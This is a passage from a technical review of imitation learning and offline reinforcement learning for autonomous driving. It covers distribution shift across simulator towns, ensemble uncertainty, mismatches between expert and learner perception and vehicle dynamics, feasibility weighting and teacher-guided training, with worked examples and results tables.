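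Later planners do better in CARLA's second town, but it isn't a very demanding test because it has the same kinds of junction as the first. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* that two methods trained in the first town succeeded nearly 100% of the time in the second. Those methods succeeded in at most 20% of drives on roundabouts, which the first town lacked.

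### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

If a policy can't be safe everywhere, it would help to know when it is out of its depth. Filos and colleagues trained several networks on the same demonstrations. Each network q estimates how likely the expert would be to choose a plan y in scene x. The networks tend to agree in familiar scenes, where they have all seen similar examples, and to disagree in unfamiliar ones. The warning signal is therefore the variance

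u(y) = Var [ log q(y | x) ]

taken over the networks. Their method, robust imitative planning, also uses the disagreement to choose a plan. One version picks the plan with the best average score, and a more cautious version picks the plan whose worst score is best.

Suppose three networks give plan A log-likelihoods of −1, −2 and −9, and give plan B −3, −3 and −4. The first network alone would choose A. The cautious version chooses B because B's worst score is −4, while A's is −9. The variance across the networks is 12.7 for A and 0.2 for B, so A should also trigger a warning.

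They trained on CARLA's first town and tested on three kinds of road missing from it:

| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 66% | 60% | 20% |
| Learning by cheating, from camera images | 0% | 50% | 8% |
| Learning by cheating, with exact surroundings | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Single network (deep imitative model) | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Several networks, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
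| Several networks, worst score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Using several networks helped on every type of road, but even the best version failed on more than half of its roundabout drives. Policies given exact information about their surroundings also failed, so poor perception can't explain all the failures.

Filos and colleagues tested the warning signal by examining 50 crashes per method and recording the policy's uncertainty four seconds before each one. Disagreement between networks was a useful warning sign, but a single network's confidence in its plan was not. They then had the policy query the expert program whenever disagreement was high, and added the expert's answers to the training data. Success rose with the number of answers, although Filos and colleagues acknowledge that such training can make a policy lose earlier skills.

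*RoCA* (2026), the conference presentation of the method tested in Singapore, uses the same idea. The method uses the variance of its predictions to choose which recordings from a new city people should label first. This reduces the labeling needed for adaptation, but it does not protect the car before those recordings are labeled.

Disagreement among the networks also indicates that a situation is unfamiliar, not that it is dangerous. If every network has learned from the same tailgating drivers, they will agree on tailgating and there will be no warning. Filtering out those drivers might make disagreement a better warning, since close following would then be unfamiliar to all the networks. Filos and colleagues could not test this because they used only expert demonstrations.

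### A test of filtering in a new place

None of these experiments trains a filtered and an unfiltered clone on the same drives and then tests both somewhere new. Part of the DiDrive study comes close by removing the action weights and the stages that depend on them, which leaves essentially a diffusion clone of all the data, including the random driving. This clone's success rate in dense traffic was 44%, compared with 85% for the complete method. But Guo and colleagues seem to have run this comparison only in Town03, apart from one row that repeats a result from Town05. They also removed the step that chooses between candidate actions, so the difference can't be attributed to the weights alone.

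Filtering the demonstrations could help or hurt a cloned policy in a new town. Without filtering, the policy repeats the bad driving it learned. But filtering leaves fewer examples of recovering from dangerous situations, which are likely to be more common on unfamiliar roads.

A suitable experiment would start with one log that has a recorded cost at every step, and train at least three clones with the same network and the same number of training steps:

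- one on all the drives
- one on only the drives within the cost threshold
- one on a random selection of all the drives, as large as the filtered set.

Filtering also shrinks the dataset, so the test needs a clone trained on a random selection of the same size. If 400 of 1,000 drives pass the filter, the filtered clone should be compared with one trained on 400 random drives and one trained on all 1,000. A fourth clone could be trained with only the unsafe moments removed and the recoveries kept, to show whether losing the recoveries is what harms the filtered clone.

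Each clone should drive in the training town and in a new one. The whole experiment should then be repeated with the towns swapped, since transfer can be much easier in one direction than the other. The new town should contain at least one kind of junction that the training town lacks. Training clones on the new town's data is also worthwhile, because it shows how hard that town is for a policy trained there.

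Suppose the unfiltered clone crashes in 6% of drives in the training town and the filtered one in 3%. If the rates in a new town are 12% and 9%, filtering still lowers the crash rate by three percentage points. If both are 12%, the benefit has disappeared, and if the filtered clone crashes in 15% while the unfiltered one stays at 12%, filtering has made the policy less safe in the new town. Crash rates need to appear alongside distance covered, because a policy that leaves the car stationary would otherwise look safe.

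Telling 12% from 9% reliably takes about 1,600 drives per policy, 16 times as many as Guo and colleagues ran in each setting. The experiment also needs several training runs per clone, because Codevilla and colleagues found that two clones trained on the same data with different random seeds could differ markedly in how often they hit other vehicles.

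## When the demonstrator and the learner differ

A policy can fail on the same roads and in the same traffic where its demonstrators drove safely if it sees less than they did, controls a different vehicle or reacts differently to the same danger. Removing unsafe drives from the data doesn't solve this problem, because the drives the policy learned from were safe for the demonstrators.

### Experts that see more than the learner

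CARLA's expert programs react to pedestrians hidden from the learner's cameras. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) measured how much this harms the learner by training the same network on data from PDM-Lite, a widely used rule-based expert, and on data from a version they had modified.

The modified expert ignores vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view, and accounts for how weather and darkness limit what the cameras show. The learner doesn't receive the speed limit as an input, so the expert also drives no faster than the typical speed of nearby vehicles.

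The original expert also had unrealistically exact information about things the learner could see. Suppose the expert is turning left across the path of a car 60 metres away, and the turn takes four seconds. The simulator gives the car's speed as exactly 14 m/s, so the car will arrive after 4.3 seconds and the expert goes. A learner that misjudges speed by 10% might make the same turn in front of a car doing 15.4 m/s, which arrives after 3.9 seconds.

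Nguyen and colleagues' expert treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it makes such a turn. If it adds six metres to the front of an oncoming car, that car appears to arrive after 3.9 seconds, and the expert waits. It also brakes for nearby visible hazards even when it predicts no collision, and drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain.

The table shows driving scores on two closed-loop benchmarks, Bench2Drive and Longest6 v2. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. Longest6 v2 routes are about 2 kilometres long, more than ten times as long as Bench2Drive's.

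| Driver | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Learner, original expert's data | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Learner, modified expert's data | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| with a simpler path-planning stage | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| with three route points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| Best learner, with more data and sensors | 62 | 95.2 |
| Modified expert | 73 | 96.8 |

Only the difference between the first two rows measures the effect of changing the expert. Both datasets covered the same places and were the same size. The gain of 11.5 points on the long routes is far larger than the spread between training runs, while the gain on the short routes is only 1.4 points. The changes in the next two rows address a mismatch in goals. The expert follows a detailed route, but the learner originally received a single point to aim for and sometimes steered straight at it despite obstacles.

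This comparison combines all the changes to the expert, so it can't separate the effect of hiding information from the effect of driving more cautiously. The two experts have the same driving score on Longest6 v2 even though the original completes all the routes and the modified one completes 93%, which suggests that the modified expert commits fewer or milder infractions. On Bench2Drive, the modified expert finishes 96.6% of routes without an infraction, compared with 92.3% for the original. Part of the learner's gain may therefore come from copying a more careful driver.

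*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) provides a smaller but more specific estimate. In this method, an expert takes over when the learner gets into trouble, and the learner then trains on what the expert did. The expert had only the learner's field of view, which is probably one reason the expert succeeded on only 81.8% of Bench2Drive routes. Without this limit, the learner's success rate was 2.9 percentage points lower and its driving score was 0.6 lower. Each version was trained only once, so the estimate is rough.

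Zhong and colleagues also handle crashes with vehicles that the learner couldn't see beforehand. They discard the expert's advice for the moments when the vehicle was out of view, because nothing in the images would explain that advice, but keep the demonstration of how to recover afterwards. *RAIL* (2026) goes further by training the teacher to suit a student that observes less, although its tests are not specific to driving.

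A simpler approach would be for the learner to recognise when it was missing something and rely more on the expert then. Haklidir (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, tried this in a simple highway simulator. In the hardest setting, each neighbouring vehicle had a 50% chance of vanishing from the learner's observations at every step. Five networks predicted the next observation, and the expert's influence increased when their predictions differed. Filos and colleagues used a similar warning signal for unfamiliar roads.

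The signal failed under heavy occlusion. A hidden vehicle appears as zeros in both the networks' input and the observation they are trained to predict, so their predictions can match perfectly even if none of them represents the vehicle. The teacher's influence fell to its minimum within about 3,000 of the 50,000 training steps. Reducing the influence on a fixed schedule gave an average return of 116.5 over three training runs, compared with 89.2 for the adaptive version. Haklidir suggests making the networks predict the full state, which the simulator can supply during training, but did not test this.

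### Manoeuvres that the learner's vehicle cannot perform

Suppose a car doing 15 m/s starts braking 17 metres from a stationary queue. It slows at 7.5 m/s² and stops after 15 metres, two metres short of the queue. A loaded van that can brake at only 5 m/s² needs 22.5 metres to stop from the same speed. If its policy copies the car's braking point, the van hits the queue at about 7.4 m/s.

*Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (Cao and Sadigh, 2021) gives less weight to demonstrations that the learner's vehicle can't follow. The method uses only the sequence of states and ignores the demonstrator's actions, since the same pedal pressure has different effects in different vehicles.

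1. A network learns from random driving in the learner's own vehicle which action leads from one state to another.
2. For each demonstration, the learner's vehicle starts in the same state in a simulator. At every step, the network chooses the action that should bring it closest to the next demonstrated state.
3. The program calculates F, the average distance between the demonstrated states and those that the learner's vehicle reached.

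The feasibility score is 1 if F is below a lower limit d_min and 0 if F is above an upper limit d_max. Between them it is

feasibility = 1 − (F − d_min) / (d_max − d_min)

In the example, even with the van braking as hard as it can, it is 1.25 metres ahead of the car's recorded position after one second, 5 metres ahead after two and 7.5 metres ahead after three. The gap averages 4.6 metres. With limits of 0.5 and 5 metres, the demonstration gets a score of 0.09 and has almost no influence on the policy.

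But the score applies to the whole demonstration. If those three seconds are part of a one-minute drive that the van can otherwise match exactly, the average distance is only 0.23 metres and the score is 1, so the policy learns the late braking at full weight. Splitting drives into short segments before scoring them would reduce this problem.

Cao and Sadigh multiply the feasibility score by a quality score:

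quality = exp( −(R − R_best)² / 2σ² )

R is the demonstration's total reward, and R_best is the highest reward of any feasible demonstration that started nearby. With σ = 100, the value used for driving, a demonstration that earned 100 less than the best one scores 0.61, and one that earned 300 less scores 0.01. If infeasible demonstrations were included, a sports car's lap could set an R_best that the van could never reach.

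They tested the method on several robots and on a simple two-dimensional driving task, in which a car had to steer around an obstacle to reach a goal. There was a slow car and a fast one. Of the 1,000 demonstrations, 30% showed good driving in the learner's own car, 60% showed poor driving in that car and 10% showed good driving in the other car. These are the final returns, where higher (less negative) is better:

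| Weighting | Slow car | Fast car |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6,218 | −6,232 |
| Feasibility only | −7,364 | −7,188 |
| Feasibility and quality | −654 | −1,429 |

In the driving test, the feasibility score alone did not help, probably because only a tenth of the demonstrations came from the other car. Feasibility mattered more in a test with a swimming robot, where almost half the data came from a robot with a different disabled joint. The return was 63 with the quality score alone and 122 with both scores. The driving test also provides little evidence about braking, since each car moved at a constant speed and the policy controlled only the steering.

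### What followed from feasibility weighting

The network in the first step can be wrong and make a feasible demonstration look infeasible. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2021) replaced that network with reinforcement learning. The learner practises following each demonstration in a simulator and earns more reward the closer it stays. The demonstration's weight falls exponentially with the distance that remains between the two after practice.

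This distance gives later steps less weight, because a vehicle that has fallen behind tends to stay behind. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, the fiftieth step has only about 0.5% of the starting weight. In driving, this could hide a dangerous manoeuvre near the end of a recording.

The new method had the highest average return on four simulated robots and a real robot arm, though its lead over the earlier feasibility score was not statistically significant on two of the simulated robots. None of the tests involved cars. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't handle demonstrations that are feasible but poor for the learner, which can happen when the demonstrator is less capable. For example, a sports car can exactly reproduce a van's timid drive, so the method would give that drive full weight.

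Zhong and colleagues use a feasibility check that is more relevant to real driving. They simulate the expert's plan with the learner's own steering and braking controller and test whether it leads to a collision. In a trial run, a significant share of the plans still did. PDM-Lite responds to most dangers by braking along its planned path, without checking that braking will be enough.

They therefore shift the path sideways in small steps, consider slowing down as well as stopping inside junctions, and keep only plans that avoid the collision. Without these extra plans, the learner's success rate on Bench2Drive fell by 5.6 percentage points. Unlike a feasibility weight, this method replaces the unsuitable demonstration with one that works for the learner. But it assumes other road users won't react over the next few moments, and it needs a simulator in which the learner can drive.

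### Data collected by a different policy

In offline learning, the data may come from a policy that drives quite differently from the one the engineers want. Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025), in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, studied this at Toyota with a camera-only policy. They collected data by running other policies in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that produces realistic images from recordings in the nuScenes dataset. Each run ended early if the car crashed, left the road, or left its route.

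The new policy chooses among 4,096 possible paths. It learns from the rewards in the data, but it must also stay close to sensible driving, because its estimates for paths that nobody tried can be far too high. The usual way to keep it close is to clone the policy that collected the data, including its crashes. Noguchi and Yamamoto instead clone a "pseudo-expert" that they construct separately for every recorded state.

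A program finds the two points on the original human drive that are nearest to the car and averages the human's future paths from those points, giving more weight to the closer one. If the human covered 10 metres in the next second from the first point and 8 from the second, and the car is a quarter of the way between them, the result is 9.5 metres. The program then picks the most similar of the 4,096 paths, called a_E. Training increases the average of

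A(s, a) log π(a | s) + α log π(a_E | s)

where A is the estimated advantage of path a over the policy's average choice, and α sets the strength of the imitation. A crash or a departure from the road or route costs 10 points of reward, and there is a small penalty for paths that differ from the pseudo-expert's.

This lookup uses the car's position but ignores its arrival time. If the human crossed a junction just before an oncoming vehicle arrived, the pseudo-expert action for a car that reaches the junction three seconds later will also be to cross. The crash penalty has to correct for this.

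Noguchi and Yamamoto tested the policies in 137 ordinary scenes and in 20 dangerous ones, where another vehicle cuts in, approaches head-on or blocks the lane. With α = 0.1, the policy completed 52.8% of its ordinary routes on average and crashed in 29.9% of dangerous runs. With α = 0, it completed only 21.6% and crashed in 87.3%. A policy cloned from the data-collecting policy crashed least often in the dangerous scenes, in 17.9% of runs, but it completed just 16% of its routes, so hardly driving may account for much of its safety.

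The choice of data mattered as much as the method. VAD and VADv2 are planners trained by imitation, to which the team added random noise at three levels so that they would make mistakes. The "random" policy picked any of the 4,096 paths with equal probability. These results are for α = 0.2:

| Data-collecting policies | Route completed | Crashes, ordinary scenes | Crashes, dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
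| VAD, noise 0.1 | 36.7% | 59.6% | 30.6% |
| VAD, noise 0.2 | 40.7% | 58.4% | 45.0% |
| VAD, noise 0.4 | 70.9% | 38.7% | 69.4% |
| VAD, noise 0.1 and 0.2 | 42.3% | 55.1% | 28.9% |
| VAD, noise 0.2 and 0.4 | 46.5% | 51.1% | 28.1% |
| VAD, noise 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 | 47.0% | 54.7% | 51.2% |
| VAD, noise 0.2 and 0.4, one-twelfth random | 46.7% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| VAD, noise 0.2, half random | 72.0% | 35.8% | 74.7% |
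| VADv2, noise 0.2 | 56.5% | 52.6% | 83.1% |

Policies trained on more random data generally completed more of their routes and crashed less often in ordinary scenes, but they crashed more often in dangerous ones. "Efficient" and "unsafe" therefore don't quite describe the two ends of the range. The policies seem to differ mainly in how readily they stop. Stopping can prevent a crash when a scooter cuts in, but it doesn't help the car make progress on an ordinary street.

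Noguchi and Yamamoto suggest that the other actions in the data explain this. Going straight compares well with random swerves, so a policy trained on both keeps going even when it should stop. If the data come from a planner that nearly always goes straight, most of the crashes follow that action, so the policy learns to avoid it.

This is plausible, but it doesn't explain every row. Training on data with noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2 led to crashes in 29% of dangerous runs, and training on 0.2 and 0.4 led to crashes in 28%, but combining all three levels led to crashes in 51%. The table has only one result per mixture and covers only 20 dangerous scenes, so some of these differences may be chance. Even the safest policies crashed in about half of the ordinary scenes, so none of these mixtures produced a safe driver.

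### Weighting a teacher's advice

A teacher can also be safe and able to drive the car but trained on a different task. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to keep moving on a simple simulated highway, then used it to help a student learn to change lanes. The student learned by reinforcement learning in the simulator, not by offline learning or cloning.

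Their safety cost rises as the time gap to another vehicle falls below 1.2 seconds. When the cost exceeds a threshold, the teacher drives for the rest of the run, and the threshold changes with how often the teacher has recently had to step in. Each of the teacher's actions then counts in the student's training with the weight

ρ = π_student(a | s) / π_teacher(a | s)

kept between fixed limits. If the teacher brakes with probability 0.8 where the student would do so with probability 0.2, the braking counts a quarter as much as the student's own experience. If the student's probability is 0.6, it counts three quarters as much.

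With the full method, the student crashed in 1% of runs in medium traffic and averaged 21.8 m/s. Without the weights, it crashed in 5% of runs and averaged 20.1 m/s. The teacher also crashed in 1% of runs but averaged only 18.8 m/s, so a student that copied it faithfully would have been safe but slow.

However, the weight measures how much the student already agrees with the teacher, not whether the teacher is right. A student that almost never brakes for a vehicle cutting in will give the least weight to the teacher's braking, which it most needs to learn. Huang and colleagues partly offset this with a separate penalty for actions to which the teacher assigns a low probability, and they increase the penalty when the student is driving unsafely. When they tested the student among vehicles recorded on an American highway, it crashed in 9% of runs, the lowest rate of the five methods they compared.

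### One drive with four labels

Suppose a recorded driver follows another car at 20 m/s, 15 metres behind, and nothing happens. To decide whether this was safe, one has to ask what would have happened if the car in front had braked. If that car brakes at 8 m/s², the gap needed to avoid hitting it is

gap = v × t + v² / 2b − v² / (2 × 8)

where v is the speed of both cars, t is the delay before the following car brakes and b is how hard it brakes. The same 15 metres then gets a different label for each of four drivers:

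| Who is following | Delay | Braking | Gap needed | 15 metres is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded driver | 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 10 m | safe |
| A policy in the same car that detects braking later | 1.0 s | 8 m/s² | 20 m | unsafe |
| A policy in a loaded van | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 25 m | unsafe |
| A policy in the same car that has learned only gentle braking | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 25 m | unsafe |

A safety label on a trajectory therefore also depends on what the driver could perceive, what the vehicle could do and how the driver would have reacted if something had gone wrong. The car in the fourth row, for example, could stop in time, but its policy wouldn't make it do so. Feasibility weighting misses the danger for both this car and the van. Either vehicle can hold a steady 20 m/s, so the drive would get full weight.

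If the log contains the gaps and speeds, a program can recalculate the safety labels when the dataset is reused for a van. This may be impossible if the log contains only the drives that passed the filter for a car, labelled "safe" without those measurements.

Differences in perception are the hardest to correct for when the demonstrators are human drivers. Nguyen and colleagues could withhold information from their expert because it was a program, and they leave open whether their approach would work with human demonstrations. A driving log doesn't record whether a driver slowed down because of a child glimpsed between two parked cars or a nod from another driver. The nearest equivalent for human data is Zhong and colleagues' rule of discarding advice whose cause the learner couldn't see, but applying it requires knowing the cause.
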